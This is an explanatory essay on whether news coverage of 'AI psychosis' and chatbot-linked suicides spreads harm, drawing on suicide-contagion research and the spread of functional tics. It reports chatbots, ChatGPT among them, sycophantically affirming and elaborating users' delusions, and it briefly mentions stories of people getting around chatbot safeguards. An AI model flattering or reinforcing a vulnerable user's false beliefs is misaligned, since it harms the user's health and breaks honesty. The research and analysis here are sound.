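# Could Public Coverage of AI-Induced Harm Spread That Harm?

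## The harms, the coverage and the ways one could affect the other

Chatbot-associated delusions are fixed false beliefs that begin or worsen while a person uses an AI chatbot heavily, whether or not the chatbot caused them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Since 2025, news reports, lawsuits and social media posts have described many people who developed such delusions, usually labelled "AI psychosis", and others who died by suicide after long use of a chatbot.

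Researchers have asked for decades whether news of one suicide can lead to more, and what reporters can do about it. Coverage of chatbot harms raises the same question for a wider set of outcomes. It also raises the newer question of whether coverage could spread harm through chatbots themselves, since a chatbot can retell these stories to its users, and developers may train later models on them.

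### Two kinds of case

Much of the evidence about the delusions comes from people who chose to come forward. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through a web form. About half came from the affected people themselves and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. The median age was 35, and two-thirds of the reports involved ChatGPT. Clinicians who read the reports judged that 102 described delusions. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 involved persecution, and 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. More than half of all the reports mentioned social isolation, and a third mentioned a broken relationship. The figures cover only cases that people reported, so they can't show how common the harm is. Nobody verified the accounts, and pairs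 of raters agreed only moderately on whether a delusion was present.

The usual course, described in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), begins with work or schoolwork. People come to trust the chatbot and move on to personal or philosophical subjects. One man started with his son's assignment and within three weeks was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. The suspected driver is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot praises and helps elaborate a formula that friends might have objected to.

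Even a well-documented case can leave the cause unclear. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old patient who came to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. Her chat logs show that ChatGPT encouraged the idea, but she had also gone 36 hours without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. The delusion cleared in hospital, then returned three months later after another stretch of poor sleep, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

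A suicide in which a chatbot may have played a part is a different kind of event and need not involve any delusion. The psychiatrist Ragy Girgis, interviewed for the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, calls such deaths "technically not AI psychosis" but groups them with it on the grounds that in both, the chatbot reinforces a thought the person already had. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, list two teenagers among the best-known cases: a fourteen-year-old who died in February 2024 after intensive use of the companion service Character.AI, and a sixteen-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025. The claims about the chatbots' role come largely from the families' lawsuits, and OpenAI disputes the one against it. The two kinds of case can overlap. Four of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues studied described a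 death by suicide.

Researchers trying to measure the effect of news coverage have better records of deaths than of delusions. Authorities register a death and its date whether or not a newspaper reports it. A doctor may never see a delusion that fades after a few weeks, and it is often hard to tell when the delusion began.

### The dispute over the name

"AI psychosis" is not in any diagnostic manual, as the Stanford psychiatry instructor Ashleigh Golden noted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Some clinicians think the term names the wrong thing. James MacCabe, who works on psychosis at King's College London, told Wired that "AI delusional disorder" would be better (relayed in a post to a language mailing list by O'Toole, 2025, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*). Psychosis can also include hallucinations and disorganised speech or behaviour, which reports of chatbot cases seldom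 mention. But on the standard definition that Girgis gives, any one of these symptoms, including delusions, is enough, so a person with a true delusion and no other symptoms does have psychosis.

The label's breadth is a more serious problem. Nielsen and Osler complain that it lumps together the worsening of an old illness, the possible start of a new one, and cases of people falling in love with a chatbot, which may not be an illness at all. John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis, reports the same confusion from the clinic. After reading the news Torous expected a wave of patients, and it never came. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), Torous sorts cases by the part the chatbot plays:

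- As a catalyst, it sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it.
- As an amplifier, it worsens an illness the person already has.
- As a co-author, it helps to develop a story or plan and encourages the person to act on it.
- As an object, it is what the delusion is about.

Torous believes that catalyst cases are very rare. The distinction matters for the question of spread. Someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers would probably have fallen ill anyway, so a rise in such cases need not mean that more people are ill.

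Critics also doubt that the condition is new. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day, and Nielsen and Osler cite a patient from 1810 who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* makes the same argument but acknowledges that books and films don't reply to people. The name "AI psychosis" also implies that the AI caused the illness. Nielsen and Osler suspect that if chatbots could cause it on their own, there would be many more clinical cases, given how many people use them. That inference depends on clinicians asking about chatbot use, which Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, were still urging them to do in August 2026.

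Au Yeung and colleagues also argue that a recognised name could help clinicians spot a pattern they would otherwise miss, give researchers shared criteria, and give regulators something to log. Despite their objections, Nielsen and Osler accept that an alarming phrase puts useful pressure on companies. The term "chatbot-associated delusions" is duller and implies only that chatbot use and delusions occurred together.

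### How the coverage began and grew

The press covered suicides linked to chatbots before it covered delusions. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites a Euronews report from March 2023 on the death of a young father and a New York Times article from October 2024 on the fourteen-year-old's case. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a large online forum, lists a Rolling Stone article from May 2025 as the earliest known story about ChatGPT and psychosis.

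Coverage picked up after that. The New York Times, Futurism and The Wall Street Journal ran long accounts between June and August 2025, and the sixteen-year-old's parents filed their lawsuit in August. In December, US state attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. By then suicide had become the main subject, at least in the 71 articles from September 2025 to January 2026 that *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined. Research lagged well behind the coverage. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual.

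Morrin and colleagues found that the harms in their sample began mostly between April and September 2025, which is also when the news stories started. Any of several other factors could have produced this cluster without contagion from the coverage. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that it soon withdrew as too sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained a memory that carried over between conversations. The number of users was also rising. The Human Line Project opened its reporting form in August, when people were perhaps most likely to write about something recent, and only 86 of the 185 reports gave a date of onset.

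### Contagion, incidence and ascertainment

Contagion here means a rise in a behaviour or condition caused by learning that others have shown it. If two people develop delusions because they used the same sycophantic model, that is not contagion, since neither needed to hear of the other. Suicide researchers use the term "Werther effect" for a rise in suicides after media reports or portrayals of suicide. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicides or suicidal thinking after media accounts of people who coped with a crisis. Safe-messaging guidance aims to favour the Papageno effect. Its rules for speaking about suicide are meant to lower the risk of imitation and encourage people to seek help.

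Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a period. Ascertainment is how likely an existing case is to be noticed and recorded. As a rough model:

recorded new cases = number of users × incidence per user × ascertainment

Suppose there are 50 new cases a year among a million users, and doctors record one in ten of them, or 5. If publicity leads doctors to ask about chatbots and they now record three in ten, the number of recorded cases rises to 15 even though no more people have fallen ill. It would also rise to 15 if the true number of cases tripled and doctors still recorded one in ten.

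Only a small share of AI psychosis cases may be recorded. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Girgis put the reported cases of AI psychosis in the double digits. OpenAI's number includes people whose illness has nothing to do with chatbots, but the gap is large enough that many cases could be unrecorded. Suicide totals are much more complete, but whether anyone checks the person's chat history can vary, and that affects whether a death is counted as chatbot-linked.

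Studies often express an effect as a rate ratio, the rate after an event divided by the rate expected without it, so 1.13 means the rate was 13% higher than expected. Researchers can estimate the expected rate with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in an outcome before and after a dated event. This method works badly when something else changes at the same time, as happened in spring 2025.

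### Routes to harm and to protection

The most familiar way coverage can do harm is by prompting imitation. A reader in distress identifies with the person in the story and comes to see the same act as a way out. This applies to suicide much better than to delusions, because people don't choose to have delusions.

Readers can also learn a method of harm from a story, even if they don't identify with anyone in it. If an article explains how someone got around a chatbot's safeguards, readers can learn that method too.

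For delusions, the more plausible route is that coverage gives distress a ready-made form. Nielsen and Osler quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that nobody can have a delusion about Jesuits without having learned about them. Similarly, a person who is already becoming unwell may pick up a theme from reading about users who "awakened" a conscious machine. Such coverage might only change what delusions are about, but it would add cases if the theme also drew people into long nights with a chatbot that agrees with them.

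The label people use to interpret their experience can change that experience. Au Yeung and colleagues describe looping effects, in which people who learn of a category start to understand themselves through it and so change what the category includes. They think heavy media attention could strengthen the loop, and they note that a person may come across the label while talking with a chatbot.

That conversation is a separate way coverage could spread harm. A model may repeat the story to a user in private, in reply to what the user has just confided, and possibly with the same sycophancy as in the original case. Editors don't see these retellings, so they can't correct them the way they can revise an article for all its readers.

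The most speculative route is through training. News stories and court filings become part of the text that later models learn from, and a model might pick up the pattern they describe, in which a chatbot goes along with a user's delusion. A user could then be harmed without having seen the coverage.

Coverage can also protect people, most simply by warning them. Torous names conversations of thousands of messages and the belief that a chatbot is sentient as warning signs, and a reader who knows this can stop early. Someone already developing a delusion may recognise their own state in another person's story. Girgis describes conviction as a scale on which only complete certainty makes a delusion, so doubt is still possible along much of it. But Morrin and colleagues found loss of insight in 40% of their reports, so a relative may often be the one who sees the resemblance.

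Recognizing the problem is useful only if the person then seeks help, and the label can discourage them from doing so. Nielsen and Osler worry that people will hide their chatbot use for fear that others will call them psychotic.

Pressure on companies changes the product, so it protects even people who never read the coverage. Au Yeung and colleagues credit public discussion with prompting the industry to add safeguards and fund research. But users can also press companies to reverse changes. According to Nielsen and Osler, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after a public outcry, then made it friendlier again within weeks when users complained that it had become cold.

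### Three views

One view is that coverage spreads harm by supplying acts, methods, themes and labels, so that some people fall ill or die who otherwise would not have. A rise in new cases after prominent stories would support this view if neither the chatbots nor the number of users had changed in that period. A larger rise among people who resembled those in the stories would support it further.

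The opposing view is that coverage protects people by warning users and their families and by forcing companies to fix their products. If this is right, there should be fewer new cases after coverage, or people should seek help earlier in an episode. It would also support this view if harmful replies became rarer after a company was criticized.

On the third view, coverage mainly changes which cases doctors, relatives and journalists count as chatbot-related. Recorded chatbot cases would then jump while total suicides and total admissions for psychosis stayed on trend. Many of the newly recorded cases would have begun before the coverage, and the average recorded case would probably become milder.

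Coverage may affect suicide and delusions differently, and its effect may also depend on the style of the story. If the total number of cases stays flat, coverage may have no effect, or it may harm some readers and protect about as many others. Telling these possibilities apart requires studies that compare kinds of story or groups of readers.

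## The case that coverage spreads harm: evidence from suicide reporting

The best evidence that coverage can spread harm comes from research on news of suicides. Long before that research, Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero takes his own life, had a reputation for causing imitative suicides, and some countries banned it. In 1897, the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation was too rare to affect a country's suicide rate. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, dates the first real evidence to 1974, when the American sociologist David Phillips showed that suicides rose after The New York Times published stories about them. Phillips named this the Werther effect.

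Of the 98 research articles that Domaradzki reviewed, 69 reported a harmful effect of media stories, 16 found no imitation, 4 found a protective effect and 9 had mixed results. This tally counts weak and strong studies equally and does not show how large the effects were.

### How researchers look for an effect

Researchers compare the number of suicides before and after an event with a known date, usually the death of a well-known person, because they can't randomly assign people to read about a real suicide and then count deaths.

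A plain before-and-after comparison is easy to fool. Suppose a country records 400 suicides in the four weeks before an actor's death and 440 in the four weeks after. The ratio is 1.10, but suicides vary with the season and may already have been increasing. An interrupted time series allows for both by fitting an equation to several years of counts. A simple version is:

log(expected deaths in month *t*) = baseline + trend × *t* + season + effect × after

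Here "after" is 1 in the months following the event and 0 in all others. The rate ratio is *e* raised to the power of "effect". Researchers also have to account for each month's count tending to resemble the previous month's, or they will be too confident in the result.

Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, used a related model to study US suicides after Williams's death in August 2014. From the pattern of monthly counts since 1999, they expected 16,849 suicides between August and December. There were 18,690, an excess of 1,841 and a rate ratio of 1.11. They report a 9.85% increase, but that is the excess as a share of observed deaths; as a share of expected deaths, it is 10.9%. The excess was greatest among men and among people aged 30 to 44.

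Celebrity deaths suit this method because the national suicide rate doesn't determine when a particular actor dies. It is much harder to tell whether everyday news coverage causes suicides, because more suicides also lead to more coverage.

### What the 2020 meta-analysis found

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled studies of this kind in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, published in the medical journal BMJ in 2020. They included only studies that counted deaths for up to two months after non-fictional reports. From 1,496 references they selected 31 studies, with data from 1947 to 2016. Their main analyses used only the 20 studies they judged to be at moderate risk of bias, leaving out 11 at serious risk.

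| What the media reported | What the researchers counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) for each extra article | 1 day |

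*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 48,789 suicides in 2025, or about 4,066 a month. A 13% increase in the month after a celebrity's suicide would mean roughly 530 more deaths, with a confidence interval of about 325 to 730. This estimate assumes that the average from studies in many countries holds for the United States, and that the celebrity is about as well known as those in the studies.

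The 30% figure applies only to deaths by one method, so it can't be added to the 13%. The news may have changed only the method for some people who would have died by suicide anyway. But total suicides also rise, so switching methods can't be the whole explanation.

### Objections to the celebrity finding

Because population data can't show who read what, none of the 14 studies establishes that the people who died had seen the coverage. There is some indirect evidence that they had. Deaths by the celebrity's method rise more than deaths overall. *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012), a review of 56 papers, reports repeated findings that the people who died after a story resembled its subject in age and sex. It also lists an early American study in which suicides among women fell during a newspaper blackout, as one would expect if newspapers had been contributing to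 them. Studies of individuals link exposure to worse mood and more suicidal thoughts, especially in people who had already considered suicide, but seldom measure suicidal behaviour.

It is also possible that coverage only brings forward deaths that would have happened a few months later. A 28-day follow-up can't rule that out. Fink and colleagues found more deaths than expected over five months, which counts against this, although something unrelated is also more likely to have raised the count over that longer period.

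Publication bias is a more serious problem. If researchers publish mainly the studies that find an effect, the average of the published studies will be too high. Without this bias, the results of small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. In the celebrity analysis, studies with results between no effect and the average seemed to be missing, and a statistical test confirmed the imbalance (P = 0.01). Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that 13% may therefore be an overestimate. Three of the 14 studies were about the same person, Robin Williams. When the researchers kept only the best of those three, the estimated increase fell to 10% (rate ratio 1.10, 1.06 to 1.15). It was also 10% when they added the studies at serious risk of bias. Neither check corrects for unpublished studies, so 10% could still be too high. The results for deaths by the same method showed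 no such imbalance.

Results also vary far more between studies than chance would explain. I², the usual measure of this variation, was 83.5% for the celebrity studies, and about 75% is considered high. Much of the variation seems to come from who died. The rate ratio was 1.17 in the six studies of entertainers and 1.08 in the eight studies of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians whom most people had probably never heard of. This is roughly consistent with the effect depending on how attached the public is to the person. But most of the entertainer studies looked at one death each, and researchers may have chosen that death because suicides seemed to rise after it. The 13% is best read as an average over very different events, some of which had no measurable effect. For example, Sisask and Värnik list a French study in which suicides increased after some celebrity deaths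 but not others.

Sceptics often cite an earlier review by the sociologist Steven Stack, in which only 36% of 419 findings from 55 studies showed a Werther effect. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that Stack had no clear rules for which studies to include, didn't assess their quality, and recorded only whether suicides increased, not by how much. Counting findings this way can miss real effects in small studies. A city with 40 suicides in a normal month would have about 45 after a 13% rise, but chance alone typically moves the count by about six in either direction, so most studies of such a city would miss the rise. And if coverage had no effect, only a few per cent of findings should show a significant increase, far fewer than 36%. Publication bias could explain part of the gap, but it would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

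### Why the result for general reporting is less reassuring than it looks

The third row of the table is the main evidence against a wider Werther effect. Most suicide coverage isn't about celebrities, and the estimate for reporting in general is almost exactly 1.

However, that figure is the change per article, whereas the 13% is the change after an event that may have produced thousands of articles. If a case led to 50 extra articles and each multiplied the rate by the estimated 1.002, the combined effect would be 1.002⁵⁰, or about 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.49. The data are compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. This extrapolation isn't a forecast, since the fiftieth article surely adds less than the first, but it shows that five studies with a typical follow-up of one day can't exclude an effect from heavy coverage.

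The studies also searched for any article that mentioned suicide, so they combined detailed accounts of deaths with articles about prevention and stories of coping. Stories of coping may help prevent suicide (the Papageno effect), so harm from some articles could cancel benefit from others. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues point out that none of the studies separated reports that followed the reporting guidelines from those that didn't.

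Research on coverage of ordinary people's suicides points to a small effect. A 1990 study by Stack linked publicised suicides of non-celebrities to a smaller increase in the US suicide rate than those of celebrities. In Japan, Stack found that only stories about Japanese people had an effect. Sisask and Värnik, who include both studies in their review, warn that researchers may not have published null results.

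### Modelling suicide as an epidemic

A time series can show that deaths rose, but not whether more people became suicidal or whether people who already were became more likely to act. In *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects by adapting an infectious disease model. They applied it to the United States after Robin Williams's death in 2014, and after the deaths of the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain within three days of each other in 2018.

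The model sorts people into three groups. *B* is everyone who isn't thinking about suicide, *I* is everyone who is, and *R* is the people who have died by suicide and whose deaths still influence the living. People can move from one group to another for reasons of their own or through contagion. In simplified form, the contagious part is:

new suicidal thoughts = *B* × (β × *I* + ε × *R*)

additional deaths = τ × *I* × *R*

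The parameter β measures how easily suicidal thoughts pass from one living person to another. ε measures how strongly knowing of a death leads people to start having such thoughts, and τ measures how strongly that knowledge leads people who already have them to die by suicide. Shaman and colleagues estimated all three from death records and from weekly calls to the national crisis line, which they used as a proxy for suicidal thoughts.

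After Williams's death, τ tripled, β rose about tenfold and ε rose more than a thousandfold. In 2018, the increases in ε and τ were roughly half as large. All three parameters returned to normal within two weeks, although the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed high for longer. On this account, news of a celebrity's suicide causes a short burst of contagion rather than a self-sustaining epidemic. The model also settled back down after Shaman and colleagues added a large artificial shock.

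The model assumes contagion from the start, so it can't independently prove that contagion occurs. Shaman and colleagues assumed that 10% of suicides in normal times are due to contagion. That figure is near the top of a published range of 0.8% to 10.3%, which describes clusters of deaths among young people. They report that changing the fixed assumptions made little difference to the results.

Crisis-line calls are also an imperfect measure of suicidal thoughts. Media or public service campaigns can prompt people to call, so some of the apparent surge in suicidal thoughts may have been an increase in people seeking help. The effect also differs between countries. Suicides increased after Williams's death in Canada and Australia too, but researchers found no significant increase in England and Wales.

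### Newly publicised methods

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues left out 19 studies of suicide methods that had been rare until the media reported them. These studies typically covered longer periods, and they include some of the most worrying evidence about reports on ordinary people.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013) studied one such method in Taiwan, where it went from almost unknown in 1998 to the second most common by 2010. They counted stories in two of the three leading newspapers between 1998 and 2002 and compared them with deaths the following day. Each story about the new method was associated with a 16% increase (7% to 26%) in next-day deaths by that method. Stories about other methods showed no such association. This fits the idea that a story does most harm when it tells readers something they didn't know. According to *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting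 Quality and Suicides* (2026), reporting guidelines ask journalists not to describe the method.

Chen and colleagues found that deaths led to coverage, with each death by the new method followed by 31% more reporting of it the next day, compared with 4% for other methods. But coverage could also have influenced deaths, and it peaked in February 2002, four months before deaths did. Deaths stayed high after newspapers lost interest. People apparently knew of the method without the news by then, so later restraint by newspapers may have come too late.

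*Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) found that newspaper articles in Hong Kong led to more suicides by familiar methods as well as by the new one. The study covered 6,958 suicides and 6,308 articles from 1998 to 2005, and nearly all the articles were about people who weren't famous. In its model, which adjusted for divorce, unemployment and property prices, each death or article can raise the chance of further deaths and articles for a while. On average, an article about the new method led to 0.56 more deaths by that method, and an article about any other method led to 0.50 more deaths by other methods, mostly within a day or two.

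These numbers are hard to believe. If each article had the estimated effect, newspaper coverage would account for almost half of all suicides in the city. The model also showed no effect of deaths on later articles, which is odd when the articles were reports of deaths. Some of the estimated effect of articles on deaths may actually be an effect of deaths on articles. The study is a reason to doubt that reports about ordinary people are harmless, but its estimates of the size of the effect aren't usable.

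A new suicide method matters less if people use it in place of another. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) examined total suicide rates for men and women separately as three new methods spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. The total rose by between 23% and 71% in five of the six comparisons and fell by 46% in the sixth, women in England and Wales between 1975 and 1992. Taiwan's total had been rising since 1992, and the trend didn't change when the new method appeared in 1999. But deaths by other methods had levelled off in 1997, so the total might have levelled off too without the new method. Most likely, some people switched methods and others died who would otherwise have lived. Little is known about press coverage in the two British episodes, so they show the possible effects of a new method but not of news about it.

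### Fiction and the dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

There is less evidence on fictional suicides. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found 12 studies, but only two both examined deaths and had no more than a moderate risk of bias. Together, these two gave a rate ratio of 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27). Both concerned the same Netflix series, *13 Reasons Why*, about a teenage girl's suicide, so they provide little evidence about fiction in general. For suicide attempts, two other studies gave a ratio of 1.33, with an interval (0.84 to 2.09) that includes no effect.

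Researchers disagree even about that series. A team led by Jeffrey Bridge estimated that there were 195 more suicide deaths than expected among Americans aged 10 to 17 in the nine months after its release. AP reported that the suicide rate in that age group in April 2017, the first full month after the release, was nearly 30% higher than in the preceding five years. The increase appeared only in boys.

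Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, found this suspicious, since the main character is a girl. Youth suicide had also been rising for years, and among males aged 15 to 19 it rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. After removing the long-term trend, Romer still found an increase among boys in April, but an equally large one in March, before the series came out. Suicide among girls rose slightly in April, but this could have been chance. Romer suggested that the series might have harmed some girls and helped others, which a national total would hide.

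Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that their models had allowed for the trend and that Romer had reproduced their April result. They added that Netflix had been showing trailers throughout March and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. They cited a second US study, *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, in which Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019) found that suicides rose among young people of both sexes but not in other age groups, though they urged caution. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that Twitter discussion of the series took off only in April, and that Bridge's forecasting method assumed a straight-line trend when the rise among boys was getting steeper.

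Romer's argument about March is stronger, because trailers would have to be as harmful as the series itself to explain that month's figures. This puts the effect on boys in doubt but doesn't show that the series was harmless, and monthly national figures are probably too coarse to settle the matter. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (2023), a review of research on the series, also notes that many articles cite the same few original studies. The evidence on news reports doesn't depend on this dispute.

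### From celebrities to chatbot cases

Almost no one in the AI cases was famous. The teenagers whose families sued were unknown to the public until after they died, so readers didn't have the long-standing attachment to them that many people had to Robin Williams. That attachment probably matters a great deal, since the effect is larger for entertainers than for lesser-known figures, so it would be a mistake to apply the 13% figure to chatbot cases.

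The typical story about a chatbot-linked death is closer to general reporting, where the estimated effect of one more article is close to zero. But a few cases have had far more coverage than is typical. A larger audience makes any effect on behaviour more likely, according to *The impact of the live broadcast of Stromae's song L'enfer* (2025), a French study of a televised song about suicidal thoughts. People can also identify with someone who isn't famous. Domaradzki distinguishes identification with people we admire from identification with people like ourselves, and *Online propagation of emotions* (2025) names both similarity and prominence as routes of contagion. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night has a lot in common with the teenagers in these stories. *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026) cites research by Madelyn Gould and colleagues that linked prominent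 newspaper coverage to the start of suicide clusters among adolescents.

The comparison between chatbots themselves and the newly publicised methods is weaker. Chatbots are also new and almost anyone can use one, but a chatbot isn't a method of suicide, and readers already know that chatbots exist, whereas the Taiwanese stories told people about something most had never heard of. The comparison is good when a story explains how someone got a chatbot to give harmful help, since that may be just as new to readers.

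General suicide reporting is therefore the better comparison for most coverage of chatbot cases, because it involves the same kind of people and story. A few teenage cases stayed in the news for weeks, and studies of non-celebrity suicides and adolescent clusters are a better guide to those. These studies suggest that the effect is smaller than after a celebrity's death and concentrated among young people who resemble the person who died.

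An effect like that would be hard to see. The US had 48,824 suicides in 2024 and almost the same number in 2025, even though coverage of chatbot cases grew quickly in the second half of 2025. A 13% increase from August to December would have added about 2,600 deaths and would probably have shown up. A 1% increase would add about 40 deaths a month, which is less than the monthly total's chance variation of about 64.

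## The case that coverage spreads harm: evidence from symptoms and other behaviours

Research on imitative suicide may be a poor guide to chatbot-associated delusions, because suicide is an act, while people don't decide to have a delusion, such as the belief that they have invented new mathematics, after reading about someone else's. Illnesses whose symptoms seem to have spread through publicity, without the patients choosing them, may be a better guide.

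The psychiatrist Michael Halassa, in *AI Psychosis?*, argues that coverage already affects the chatbot cases in this way. He says headlines about chatbots that "manipulate" people or "prey" on them create a story that influences how users experience a chatbot and gives them a way to explain their distress afterwards. Halassa suggests some unconsciously take on the role of "AI victim" because it is easier to accept than having a mental illness.

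If Halassa's first claim is right and coverage makes chatbots seem more like minds, it could add cases, since a belief that the AI was conscious was one of the most common delusions in the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied. If coverage only supplies an explanation afterwards, as the second claim holds, the person was already ill. Halassa offers no data for either claim. Coverage could also make chatbots seem less like minds, because an article about sycophancy may teach readers that they are talking to a program that flatters everyone. Chat logs can partly test the second claim, since they show whether the user or the chatbot raised an idea first. In the case that Pierre and colleagues described, the logs show that ChatGPT encouraged the delusion, so someone who adopts the role of victim may also have been harmed.

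Halassa's "AI victim" would be a looping effect, the philosopher Ian Hacking's term for the way people change in response to a label and so change what the label covers. This can happen because people, unlike quarks, can find out how experts classify them. Hacking's main example was multiple personality. When a few psychiatrists began diagnosing it around 1970, a patient typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17, and clinicians had come to expect patients to have many.

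"AI psychosis" could loop in the same way. A man distressed after months with a chatbot companion reads about the condition, recognises himself and sends his story to a support group. Researchers then use such stories to describe the condition, and the next person reads their description. But a loop may only change what people say about an illness, or lead them to get help sooner, without making anyone ill.

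### More cases, a new form or a new theme

Suppose that 100 people in a city develop a serious mental illness each year, and that 20 of them have delusions. Heavy coverage of chatbot cases could change this in three ways:

- **Number:** 110 people now fall ill, 10 of whom would otherwise have stayed well.
- **Form:** 100 people still fall ill, but 30 of them have delusions. The extra 10 would otherwise have had some other illness, such as depression.
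- **Theme:** 100 people still fall ill and 20 still have delusions, but 10 of those delusions are now about chatbots instead of, say, the secret police.

A researcher who counted only delusions about chatbots would see a rise in the third case and probably in the other two. Telling the three cases apart requires counts of all delusions and of all serious mental illness, and even those counts can mislead if doctors have become better at noticing these conditions.

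### Tic-like behaviours and social media videos

Functional tic-like behaviours resemble the tics of Tourette syndrome, and patients don't produce them on purpose. Tourette syndrome usually begins between the ages of five and seven with small movements such as blinking, and it affects more boys than girls. Functional tics tend to start suddenly in adolescence, mostly in girls, with complicated gestures and whole phrases. Martindale and Mink (2022) write in *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* that the condition used to be uncommon at any age. From 2019, clinics in several countries began seeing many more cases, while videos by influencers who said they had Tourette syndrome drew tens of millions of views.

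The best evidence that the videos mattered is that patients resembled the influencers too closely for chance to be a plausible explanation. Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2022), in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior*, compared the symptoms of 32 patients at a clinic in Hanover with those of a popular German YouTuber. Like the YouTuber, seven of the patients kept saying "Pommes", the German for French fries, and 20 threw food or other objects.

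The sex of the patients also fits the view that influencers spread the behaviours. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) cites an international registry of 294 patients, 87% of them female. The best-known influencers posting in English and Danish were young women. In Germany, where the YouTuber was a man, half of the Hanover patients were male.

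However, the Hanover clinic included only patients who had seen such videos, so its study can't show how many cases the videos caused. Fifteen of the 32 patients also had Tourette syndrome, and 30 had other psychiatric symptoms. In many of them, the videos may have changed the form of an existing problem.

Better evidence on numbers comes from England. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of tics in children* (Jack, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used the medical records of almost 3.9 million children and teenagers. Among girls aged 12 to 18, the rate of newly recorded tics rose from 2.5 per 10,000 a year in 2015–2019 to 13.1 in 2021, or about one extra case a year for every thousand girls. Among boys of the same age, it rose from 4.6 to 6.2. Publicity may have made parents and doctors quicker to notice tics, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why the rate rose fivefold in teenage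 girls but by 55% in younger girls and by less in boys.

Jack and colleagues suspect the stress of the pandemic. The monthly rate in teenage girls peaked in March 2021, towards the end of England's third lockdown, and then began to fall. Other functional disorders also became more common. Cavanna, Spini and colleagues report in *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* (2024) that US specialists diagnosed 60% more new patients with functional movement disorders in the first eight months of the pandemic. Only 4 of the 45 new patients had tic-like behaviours, and influencers' tics are unlikely to have caused the other 41 cases.

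But the pandemic can't have started the German outbreak. The YouTuber launched his channel in February 2019, and 19 of the 32 Hanover patients fell ill before COVID-19 reached Germany.

Figures on exposure also don't settle how much the videos contributed. In the studies that Gary and colleagues reviewed, the share of patients who had seen tic videos ranged from 18% at one clinic to 100% at others, some of which had selected patients because they had seen the videos. In the registry it was 57%. These percentages mean little unless we know how many healthy teenagers had watched the same videos. One clinic in Birmingham had a comparison group. About half of its patients with functional tics had seen such videos, but none of its 44 patients with other functional movement disorders had. However, the comparison patients had fallen ill at an average age of 39, against 21 for the tic patients, so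 they had probably spent much less time on TikTok anyway.

*Call for action* (Müller-Vahl, Szejko and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by tic specialists, describes something very like Hacking's loop. It cites a 2024 German survey in which people named swearing and insults as especially characteristic of Tourette syndrome, but only 5% of patients in one group it also cites had tics of that kind. Doctors had made a related mistake, diagnosing 30 of the 32 Hanover patients with ordinary tics or Tourette syndrome. Specialists responded in 2023 with separate criteria for functional tics.

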